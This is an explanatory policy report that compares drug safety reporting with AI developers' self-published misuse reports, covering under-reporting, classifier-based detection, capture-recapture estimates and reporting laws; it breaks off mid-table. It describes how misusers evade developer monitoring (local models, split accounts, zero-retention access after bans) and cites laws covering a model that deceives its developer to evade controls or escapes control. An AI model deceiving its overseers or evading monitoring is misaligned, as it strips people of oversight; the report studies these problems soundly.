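# How far to trust AI developers' own misuse reports: a comparison with drug safety reporting

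## Two industries in which companies report harm from their own products

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of reports of harm from drugs already on the market. The manufacturer, meaning the company that holds a drug's licence, does much of this work. By law it must gather reports of harm, assess them and send them to a regulator. Since 2024 several AI developers (companies that train AI models and offer them to users) have published comparable accounts of misuse, meaning the use of a model to do harm or to break the developer's rules against harmful use. They publish these accounts mostly by choice, and outsiders rarely check them.

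In both industries, the company that knows the most about a product's harms also has the most to lose by reporting them. A drug manufacturer holds the trial data, sales figures and complaints. If reports point to a real problem, the FDA, the US drug regulator, may change the drug's label, restrict its use or, in rare cases, remove it from the market. An AI developer holds the records of what users asked its models and what the models produced, and each serious case it discloses can alarm customers and legislators. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. It argues that testing before release cannot fill this gap because the most serious risks often appear only in real use, and it recommends a reporting system for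 AI like those in other fields.

Researchers, inspectors and courts have spent decades finding out how well drug companies report harm from their own products. Their findings can help readers decide how far to trust an AI developer's own account of misuse.

### How drug safety reporting works

Before a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer tests it in clinical trials, which are usually too small, too short and too selective about patients to reveal rare or delayed harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 participants, and a single case would prove little, because livers also fail in people who never took the drug. Once a million patients take it, about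 100 will suffer liver failure, but somebody still has to notice the cases and connect them.

Modern systems for reporting harm from drugs grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in many countries gave thalidomide, a sedative, to pregnant women in the late 1950s. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian doctor, wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies born to women who had taken it had severe malformations, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5%. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, voiced the same suspicion that year, and neither man worked for the manufacturer.

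The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide* describes the changes that followed: more extensive animal testing, much stronger powers for national regulators, and systems to catch side effects soon after a drug's release. Britain set up one of these systems, the Yellow Card, in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects to the authorities. According to New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2018), the World Health Organization began a three-year pilot of international reporting in 1968. Its purpose was to pool reports from many countries, so that patterns too faint to see in one country's reports would show up sooner.

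All these systems record adverse events, meaning any harmful medical occurrence after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The definition is deliberately broad because doctors would rarely report anything if they had to prove the cause first.

A patient who develops jaundice two weeks after starting a new tablet may tell her doctor or pharmacist, or phone the company. The Institute of Medicine's *Current Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2007) describes two routes for the report, which can go straight to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which passes it on. If it goes to the manufacturer, the company's safety staff record it and judge whether the outcome was serious and whether the drug's label already mentions the event. If the event is serious and not on the label, an expedited report must reach the FDA within 15 days. The company reports other events in periodic batches.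 FDA staff then look for clusters across the whole database. Because the reports can point to a possible danger but not establish it, a suspicious pattern leads to further study, for instance in large collections of health records, before the agency acts.

For many years that database was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved its contents into a successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Most of the research on drug reporting concerns FAERS, so this report uses the older name.

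Nearly all reports in FAERS come through manufacturers. FDA's *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015) lists 1,204,685 reports entered in 2014, of which 34,246 came directly from patients and health professionals. Manufacturers sent the other 97%. Their share was 94% in 2006 and grew because expedited reports more than tripled by 2014, while direct reports rose by about 60%.

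That figure can mislead because manufacturers relay most reports but seldom witness the harm. FDA's *FAERS Reporting by Healthcare Providers and Consumers by Year* (2015) sorts reports, including those first sent to the manufacturer, by whether a physician, pharmacist, nurse or consumer made them. A company can delay such a report, describe it badly or lose it, but the original witness will probably still remember the harm and can always report it to the FDA as well.

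### How AI misuse reporting works

A misuse report is a developer's published account of misuse it has found and stopped. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out the usual steps on *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its investigators' work. The team finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners or public sources. It works out what the user was doing and, if there is enough evidence, who the user was. It then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant".

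The same AI developer notices the harm, investigates it, closes the case and decides whether to tell anyone else. A drug manufacturer also makes some of these decisions, but the law sets the criteria for what it must report to a regulator.

Misuse reporting by AI developers took its present form on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day, described the same groups in more technical detail. OpenAI undertook to keep the public informed "when warranted" and Microsoft "as appropriate", which left both companies discretion over when to report.

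OpenAI has published most often. It issued two more reports in 2024, both on covert influence operations (campaigns to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are), and compilations of cases in February, June and October 2025. Its publications of June, August and October 2026 cover only one or two operations each. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October 2026 and concerns a Russian and an Iranian campaign.

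Anthropic's series of misuse reports began with *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which has March 2025 in its title but came out on 23 April. A second collection of cases followed in August 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, covers a single operation. The next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September 2026 and ranges from hacking and fraud to biological misuse.

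Google and Microsoft also run large security businesses, so they see attacks on their customers as well as activity on their own models. Google published its first study in January 2025 and updated it that November with the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), named after the Google Threat Intelligence Group. Further instalments followed in February, May, September and November 2026. In the May instalment, Google names three sources of evidence: its Gemini models, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. Microsoft returned to the subject in March 2026, and again in April with *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026).

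### Four questions about trust

Whether to trust these reports depends on several things, and a report can do well on one and badly on another.

The first question is whether the reported cases are true. A drug report is true if a real patient took the product and fell ill as described. A misuse report is true if the accounts did what the developer describes and the developer has correctly identified who was behind them. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI both reported the same five cases, which is some evidence that the cases are true. The evidence is limited because the companies were business partners and OpenAI's account rests partly on Microsoft's, which had identified the activity and told OpenAI about it.

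Even if every case in a report is true, the report may leave out most of the harm. Drug safety specialists call the share of harmful events that never enter the system under-reporting, and they try to estimate it. They also look for the total number of patients treated, the denominator they need to turn a count of cases into a rate. AI developers don't claim that their misuse reports are complete. Microsoft called its five groups "a sample of observed activity". Anthropic introduced its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and stated that they were not typical misuse. This openness is welcome, but it doesn't show how much misuse each company found in total, and the amount each missed is even harder to know.

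Timeliness also matters, because a warning does little for the next victim if it comes after the damage. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November, which is quick for an investigation of that size. The September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the public may have waited about nine months to read about the earliest cases. Anthropic also shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Such private warnings can go out long before public ones, but outsiders usually cannot see when they were sent.

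The last question is whether the conclusions drawn from the cases are sound. Even when reports are true and prompt, people can draw bad conclusions from them, most often by treating striking cases as ordinary ones. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases can show that unskilled people have carried out such attacks with a model's help, but not how often this happens, because the company picked them for their novelty. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that a human being usually still directs attacks that use AI. The two statements are compatible, and Anthropic also found that people chose the targets. But Microsoft's claim is about what usually happens, and supporting a claim of that kind requires a count of ordinary cases.

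### Where the comparison is weak

Drug harm is mostly accidental, so patients and doctors have little reason to conceal a bad reaction. People who misuse AI models, by contrast, do so deliberately and try to hide it. Their victims may not expose the misuse either, since someone can report a fraudulent email without knowing that a model wrote it. Developers also have a reason to stay silent that drug manufacturers mostly lack, because publishing how they caught one group may teach the next group how to avoid detection.

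Unlike an adverse drug reaction, deliberate misuse can also move to another company's product, because a banned user can open an account elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed and that turned out to be the work of an actor OpenAI had already banned. A fall in the misuse one developer finds may therefore mean only that the misusers have moved to another company.

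The second weakness is that an AI developer is often the first to see harm from its product, because the evidence is in its own server logs. In drug safety, the first to see harm is nearly always an outsider. There are important exceptions in AI. The 2024 investigation began outside OpenAI, and a developer sees nothing when users download a model and run it on their own machines. Still, misuse has far fewer independent witnesses than drug reactions do, which makes a developer's silence harder to detect. The same logs could also help anyone who wants to check a developer's reports. Drug manufacturers don't observe patients taking their tablets, but a developer that runs its own models can, in principle, count every account and conversation it has examined, so it may already have the denominator that drug researchers struggle to estimate.

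Causation is hard to establish in both fields, but in different ways. McBride could compare the rate of malformation among babies exposed to thalidomide with the ordinary rate. The corresponding quantity in AI misuse is what Anthropic calls "uplift", the harm an attacker did with AI beyond what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the attacker would have done without AI, and there is no obvious group of similar attackers to use for comparison. Even when logs show that a criminal used a model at every step, it can be unclear how much difference the model made.

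The incentives are also not quite the same. A drug manufacturer gains little by publicising a side effect of its own drug, while an AI developer can gain from a misuse report because it advertises the developer's vigilance and, less directly, the power of its models. WDBO, an Orlando radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing when it released the September 2026 report, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety concerns two days earlier. The timing is not evidence that either event influenced the report.

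A developer's interests can also influence which cases it reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably run from China, that spread the claim that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI called the underlying debate legitimate, and its findings may well be correct, but because it depends on data centres, it had a commercial interest in publicising them. A sceptic therefore has to ask why a developer chose to report a particular case, as well as what it left out, which is the main worry with drug companies' reports.

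Finally, a drug on sale for twenty years contains the same molecule throughout, so reports about it accumulate, a weak pattern can become a strong one, and even a late report describes the drug that patients are taking. AI developers replace their models within months, so a late report may describe an old model. In February 2024 OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking, which agreed with earlier tests of GPT-4. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. Even that report was almost entirely about the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its output, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos classes.

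## How harm comes to the company's notice, and how much never does

A drug manufacturer can report only the harm it hears about, mainly from doctors, pharmacists and patients. To find out how much harm goes unreported, researchers search intensively for it in a group of patients, for instance by reading every hospital record, and then check how many of the cases appear in the official reporting system. These studies usually count adverse drug reactions, meaning adverse events that the drug probably or possibly caused.

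### How many drug reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries, which yielded 43 estimates of the under-reporting rate. The median was 94%, meaning that the reporting system had received about six of every 100 reactions the researchers found. The rate did not differ significantly between hospitals and general practices.

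The middle half of the estimates put the share of reactions that go unreported between 82% and 98%. If 82% go unreported, each report stands for between five and six reactions. If 98% do, each report stands for 50. A regulator therefore has no fixed number by which it can multiply its reports to get the true total.

There is some sign that doctors in general practice report serious reactions more reliably. Five of the ten general-practice studies in the review allowed a comparison, and their median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, median under-reporting of serious reactions was still 95%, based on five of eight studies. Another 19 studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

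For individual reactions, estimates of the share of cases reported vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. The same review cites Australian results, in which one centre reported 71.6% of its 81 cases of severe skin reactions. Among 80 patients with anaphylaxis (a sudden, severe allergic reaction) to drugs other than antimicrobials, the figure was 47.5%. A single centre may report a larger share of cases than the country as a whole, so the Australian results may not be typical.

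Many adverse drug reactions go unreported even where the law requires health professionals to report them. France has such a law, yet Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, estimated that only 6.1% of drug-induced kidney injuries at Amiens University Hospital in early 2019 reached the national database. About 53% of the reported cases were of the highest grade of severity, compared with 18% of the unreported ones, and patients in the reported cases were four times as likely to have needed dialysis. Injuries that began before the patient came to hospital were more than three times as likely to reach the database as those that developed during the stay. Anyone who studied only the reports would therefore misjudge both the number of cases and what a typical case looks like.

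### Why doctors and patients do not report

To report a drug reaction, a doctor has to suspect the drug rather than the illness, think a report worthwhile, know where to send it and find the time to write it. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that a reaction a clinician recognises may still never reach the national system.

Research on the reasons for under-reporting points mainly to what health professionals know and believe. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found both knowledge and attitudes strongly related to under-reporting. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) combined 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how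 to report a reaction. Patients also under-report, and *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic review of that problem.

All these losses occur before the manufacturer learns of the harm. Even if a company forwarded every report on the day it arrived, the regulator would learn of only a small fraction of the harm, so the 94% figure is not evidence of concealment. Late reporting by manufacturers is a separate failure because it concerns cases already in the company's files.

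Manufacturers can look for harm that nobody reports to them. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this at the Mexican drug company Laboratorios Sophia, in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. For a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears, they compared the number of reactions people reported unprompted per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number found per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. The ratio of the two rates measures how much the company would miss if it only waited for reports.

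### How developers detect misuse

Developers usually start looking for misuse in the requests that reach their own servers, and the first check is automatic. A program called a classifier, often itself a small AI model, scores a request or an answer for signs of a particular kind of harm. It can block the exchange, flag it for a person to examine, or both. Google lists classifiers among its defences for Gemini, along with protections inside the model and closing malicious accounts.

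A single blocked request can lead a company to many more users. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and escape the immune system better. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic, which investigated further and found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers.

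The second stage, investigating whole accounts, relies much more on human judgement. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI uses human reviewers as well as automated systems. Investigators read through an account's history, look for links to other accounts, and compare what they find with outside events. In one of Anthropic's cases, news websites that looked independent published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Investigators used the sites' shared hosting to connect about 70 of them to a single Claude account, which they traced to a French advertising agency.

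Investigators can also search without waiting for an alert. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends. This search is the closest thing in Anthropic's September 2026 report to drug researchers' intensive searches, because Anthropic reviewed a defined period and counted the innocent cases as well as the worrying ones.

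How much an investigation reveals depends partly on how careless the users are. Anthropic linked three influence operations to Iranian state institutions partly because the people running them repeatedly mentioned their locations, employers and roles in conversation with Claude. If they had been more discreet, Anthropic might have found suspicious accounts without learning who owned them.

Some cases begin with a tip from outside. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and how the company found each. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations. A warning from OpenAI about a returning user on OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian-aligned material every day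 through a local radio station. Anthropic rated that operation category four of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads, and rated none of the others higher. It is only one case, but it suggests that internal detection can miss even an operation with a substantial audience.

Public sources can also start an investigation, although in the influence cases Anthropic uses them mostly to check and complete what it already has. It may see people planning a campaign and writing its material, but it can't see what happens after the campaign goes live, so it turns to news reports, open research and data from other platforms. Google can also learn about a case from the victim's side, through Mandiant's investigations of break-ins.

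Drug manufacturers thus tend to learn of an injury first and then have to work out whether their product caused it, while AI developers tend to see how someone is using their product and have to predict whether that use will lead to injury.

### What detection misses

These methods do not work on models that people download and run on their own machines, because the developer never sees the requests. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Schneier (2025) predicted in June 2025 that misuse reports would soon stop being useful, because attackers would be running their models locally by the following year and the public would no longer be able to see what they were doing.

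So far he has been partly right. In September 2026 Anthropic was still finding spies and criminals on the models it hosts. But one of its cases shows how it might lose this visibility. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so it stayed in operation after Anthropic's ban stopped the design work. If the consultant had also used a local model to design it, Anthropic would have no record of the case. The continuing cases on hosted models also don't show that few people have switched to local ones, because a developer cannot count the people who have left.

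A developer can also lose its record of activity on its own servers. Under zero data retention, which is popular with banks, hospitals and other businesses that handle sensitive information, the developer deletes prompts and answers after processing them. Some customers use the models through a cloud company. AWS's *Data retention* explains that in its zero-retention mode, AWS neither stores requests nor shares them with the model's developer.

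Automated checks can still examine each exchange as it happens. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* likewise says that its classifiers can recognise espionage and data extortion only by looking across many requests. Anthropic has already faced this problem. After it banned the accounts behind the platform for life-science researchers, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

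Anthropic first responded by keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, starting on 9 June 2026, when customers used its most capable class of models, even if they otherwise had zero retention. Its staff could read a conversation only in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system had flagged it. Many businesses objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies including Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that Anthropic reversed the policy less than three months after introducing it.

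The two developers have announced replacements that would detect patterns over time without showing the developers' staff the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses the data and sends any warning directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but sees the content only if the customer chooses to share it.

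These systems could catch misuse that checks on single exchanges would miss, such as a thief using a company's stolen credentials. They also put the AI developer in much the same position as a drug manufacturer. The customer sees the misuse first, as a doctor sees a drug's side effects first, and may be too busy, embarrassed or worried about liability to pass on the details. The developer might then be able to publish the number of alerts of each type but not say what happened in any of them.

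Misuse can also be hard to see when it is split across accounts or companies. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news, which would have looked like 29 smaller problems until somebody connected them. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played invented people, a second company's model suggested replies for paid workers to send, and another model produced pictures. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude's personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The makers of the other models could have seen the suggested replies and pictures without seeing that they were used to deceive people.

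Harmful work is also hard to detect because it often looks like ordinary work. The dating apps' instructions to Claude read like those for a normal role-play or companion service, and Anthropic concluded that neither the deception nor the way the apps made money was visible in any single conversation. It had similar trouble with a buyer in Moscow sourcing goods with both civilian and military uses. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as many honest purchasing managers do.

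In biology, context may not show whether a use is harmful either. Two of Anthropic's cases involved research on venoms and toxins with largely medical aims, and its classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic argues that a classifier cannot permit the beneficial uses of such knowledge while preventing the harmful ones, because it cannot reliably tell what the user intends. The number of cases a developer finds therefore depends partly on where it sets the boundary between acceptable use and misuse. Drug safety experts face a similar problem when they disagree about whether a drug caused a patient's kidney failure, but they do agree that the kidney failure occurred.

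### Why more cases need not mean more misuse

The number of misuse cases a developer detects is the number that occur multiplied by the share it catches. Suppose 1,000 operations misuse a developer's models in each of two years. If the developer catches 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, its count doubles from 100 to 200 while the amount of misuse stays the same.

Developers keep improving their detection, and each investigation helps them recognise the next case. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Its next report could easily contain more weapons cases even if no more people are seeking such help. It could also contain fewer, if the new classifiers block requests early and the users give up. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to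 the growing share of higher-risk users among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Reports therefore didn't rise simply because Americans were taking more medicine, but the comparison can't show whether the drugs had become more dangerous or doctors more willing to report. A rising count of AI misuse cases alone likewise can't show whether misuse has increased or detection has improved, though a developer could measure its detection rate directly with planted test cases.

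### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If 40% of the second group carry marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of the whole population.

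To apply this to reports of harm, let n1 be the number of cases on the first list, n2 the number on the second, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list as of all cases. That gives m / n2 = n1 / N, which rearranges to:

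N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a developer finds 120 operations that misuse its models, journalists, security firms and other outsiders find 50, and 20 operations are on both lists. The estimated total is 120 × 50 / 20 = 300, of which the developer found 40%. Together the two lists contain 150 different operations (120 + 50 − 20), which leaves an estimated 150 that nobody has found.

When the counts are small, statisticians often prefer a slightly different formula, named after Chapman, which adds one to each of the three counts before the calculation and subtracts one from the result. In the invented example it gives 293 instead of 300. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies this formula to food poisoning.

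The assumption of independence is a much bigger worry, and tips can easily break it. Suppose there are really 300 operations, and the outsiders tell the developer about 15 of the 30 on their list that it had missed. The developer now has 135 cases, of which 35 are also on the outsiders' list. The formula gives 135 × 50 / 35, or about 193. The developer has found 45% of all operations but appears to have found 70%, because the tips added 15 cases to the overlap that it hadn't detected itself.

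The developer can cause the opposite error by acting quickly. If it shuts down an operation before launch, outsiders may never discover it. If this removes ten of the 20 shared cases from the outsiders' original list, the estimate rises to 480, and the developer appears to have found a smaller share of the cases than it did.

| Invented case, with a true total of 300 | Developer's list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimated total | Developer's apparent share | Developer's true share |
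|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 120 | 50 | 20 | 300 | 40% | 40% |
| Outsiders share 15 tips | 135 | 50 | 35 | 193 | 70% | 45% |
| Early bans hide 10 cases from outsiders | 120 | 40 | 10 | 480 | 25% | 40% |

Both problems occur in practice. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with tips, and Anthropic reports shutting down several operations before they could build an audience. The first problem is easier to correct, provided the developer records how it learned of each case. An analyst can then count each tipped case only on the list of whoever found it first, which restores the estimate of 300 in the invented example. Clumsy, conspicuous operations are much harder to correct for. They are more likely to attract everyone's attention, which also increases the overlap and makes the total look smaller than it is.

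Researchers have used capture-recapture for drug reactions several times, including in the Amiens study of kidney injuries. Rey and colleagues searched hospital data and patients' records and found 445 injuries that drugs had probably or possibly caused. The national database of reported reactions contained 36 from the same hospital and period, 27 of which the search had also found. The formula gives 445 × 36 / 27, or about 593 injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from 485 to 702. By this estimate, even the careful search of records found only about 75% of the cases, and neither source included 139 of them.

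With only two lists, the researchers could not test statistically whether the lists were independent. They argued that the lists probably were, because the hospital department that supplied the data does not usually report reactions to the regional drug safety centre. With a third list, a model can allow for dependence between each pair, as *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* did using three sources on a bacterial infection. For AI misuse, the three lists might come from the developer, rival developers and outside investigators.

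The lists also have to use the same definition of a case. Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, applied the method at another French hospital, in Angers, and estimated that drugs caused 20% of kidney injuries, compared with 38% in Amiens. Rey and colleagues attributed the difference largely to how the two teams identified cases, since the Angers team relied on diagnosis codes while their own team read the patients' records. Two AI developers' counts could differ by at least as much if they define an operation differently, or if one counts people and the other counts accounts.

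Finally, somebody has to recognise when two entries describe the same case. A Taiwanese study of miscarriage after swine flu vaccination, *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, could match entries by each resident's unique identifier and the dates of vaccination and diagnosis. People who misuse AI models have no such identifier, and companies often give the same group different names. Outsiders may also know that an operation used AI but not whose model it used. They then cannot tell which of their cases the developer could have detected, and including cases it could not have detected would make the estimated total too high.

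## What the law requires companies to report, and how fast

Drug law gives manufacturers little choice about what to tell regulators, because they must report a serious adverse event even if they doubt that their drug caused it. The AI laws that American states have passed since 2025 set a much higher threshold for reporting, and few of the cases in developers' misuse reports come close to meeting it.

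### The American rule for drugs

The main American rule is a federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.80, which eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. It requires a manufacturer to promptly review everything it learns, from any source and any country, about adverse events associated with the use of its drug, "whether or not considered drug related". These include intentional overdoses and harm from drug abuse, so a manufacturer can't leave out a case because the patient misused the drug.

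A company can do little with a rumour that somebody somewhere fell ill. FDA guidance therefore lists four things that a company needs before it submits a report:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable person who reported the event
- a suspect drug
- an adverse event or a death

A description such as "a woman in her fifties" is enough, even without the patient's name. "Several people at the clinic" is too vague, so the company should go back and ask for more. None of the four items is evidence that the drug caused the event.

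Two tests then determine how quickly the report must reach the FDA. An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate threat to life, a hospital admission or a longer stay, lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect. Doctors can also judge an event serious if it endangers the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. An example is an allergic attack that needs intensive treatment in an emergency room. A reaction counts as life-threatening only if it put the patient's life in immediate danger as it happened, not merely because a worse version could have been fatal.

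An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. An event is also unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label indicates. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, the event is unexpected because it is more severe.

A manufacturer must file an expedited report of any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of first receiving the information. It must also investigate the event and report anything new within 15 days of learning it. If it can't find out more, it should keep a record of its attempts. A distributor whose name is on the label has the same duty, but can meet it by sending the report to the manufacturer within five days.

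Most other events go into periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Each report contains an analysis of the period's cases, a history of what the company did in response, and an individual report on every case the company has not already reported. The FDA therefore also receives reports of many minor and familiar reactions, but it receives them later.

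Each individual report includes the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, other medicines, and the drug's lot number. It also records whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient resumed it, which is useful evidence of whether the drug caused it. Each case keeps the same number in later reports, so that FDA staff don't mistake an update for a second patient.

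The regulation also requires the company to have written procedures for finding, receiving, evaluating and reporting adverse events. The company must keep records of all the events it knows about, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years, so an inspector can compare what it knew with what it reported.

Under the regulation, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may still deny that it did. This provision is there because manufacturers may worry that a report will be taken as a confession.

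The principle that suspicion is enough has one important exception. When an event comes from a study the company runs after the drug's approval, the company must file an expedited report only if it concludes there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event. Researchers running a study systematically record illnesses, including many unrelated to the drug, whereas a doctor who contacts the company usually has some reason to suspect the drug.

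### The European rule for drugs

In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC requires manufacturers to report every serious suspected adverse reaction, from anywhere in the world, to EudraVigilance, the EU's central database, within 15 days of learning about it. They have 90 days to report suspected reactions that are not serious and occur in the EU. The 15-day deadline applies whether or not the label already mentions the reaction, so European regulators receive reports of known serious reactions sooner than the FDA does.

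Unlike "event," the word "reaction" implies some link to the drug, but the practical difference is small. European guidance treats an unprompted report from a doctor or patient as a suspected reaction, even if the person never mentions cause. A company that disagrees with the doctor can add its own opinion but can't withhold the report.

Each manufacturer must also have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance who lives and works in the EU. This person is responsible for the company's safety monitoring system, so regulators know whom to ask about late or missing reports.

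### Three American state laws on AI

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report what the laws call critical safety incidents, but only California's is in force so far. California enacted its law, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains the text. In 2026, New York's legislature rewrote the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to match California's law more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same definitions.

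All three laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that developers trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result of unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or of their alteration or theft.
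- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Most misuse could qualify only as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or carry out, "with no meaningful human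 oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

A misuse case therefore has to meet conditions on both the scale of the harm and how it came about. Suppose a gang uses a model to steal $2 billion, and its members check and approve each step. The loss is twice the threshold, but the theft doesn't qualify under the provision on autonomous crime because people supervised it. The developer would have to report the same theft if the model had carried it out alone.

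The definition leaves unclear whether a developer must report a case in which a large risk causes a small harm. Suppose a model gives expert help with a biological weapon that could have killed thousands, and the weapon kills three people. One could say that a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, or that the risk has not materialised because the catastrophe didn't happen. A developer that preferred not to report could choose the second, narrower reading.

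The laws also exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A developer therefore has to judge how much difference its model made before it knows whether it must report, while a drug manufacturer can report before deciding whether its drug caused the harm.

The laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions:

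| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
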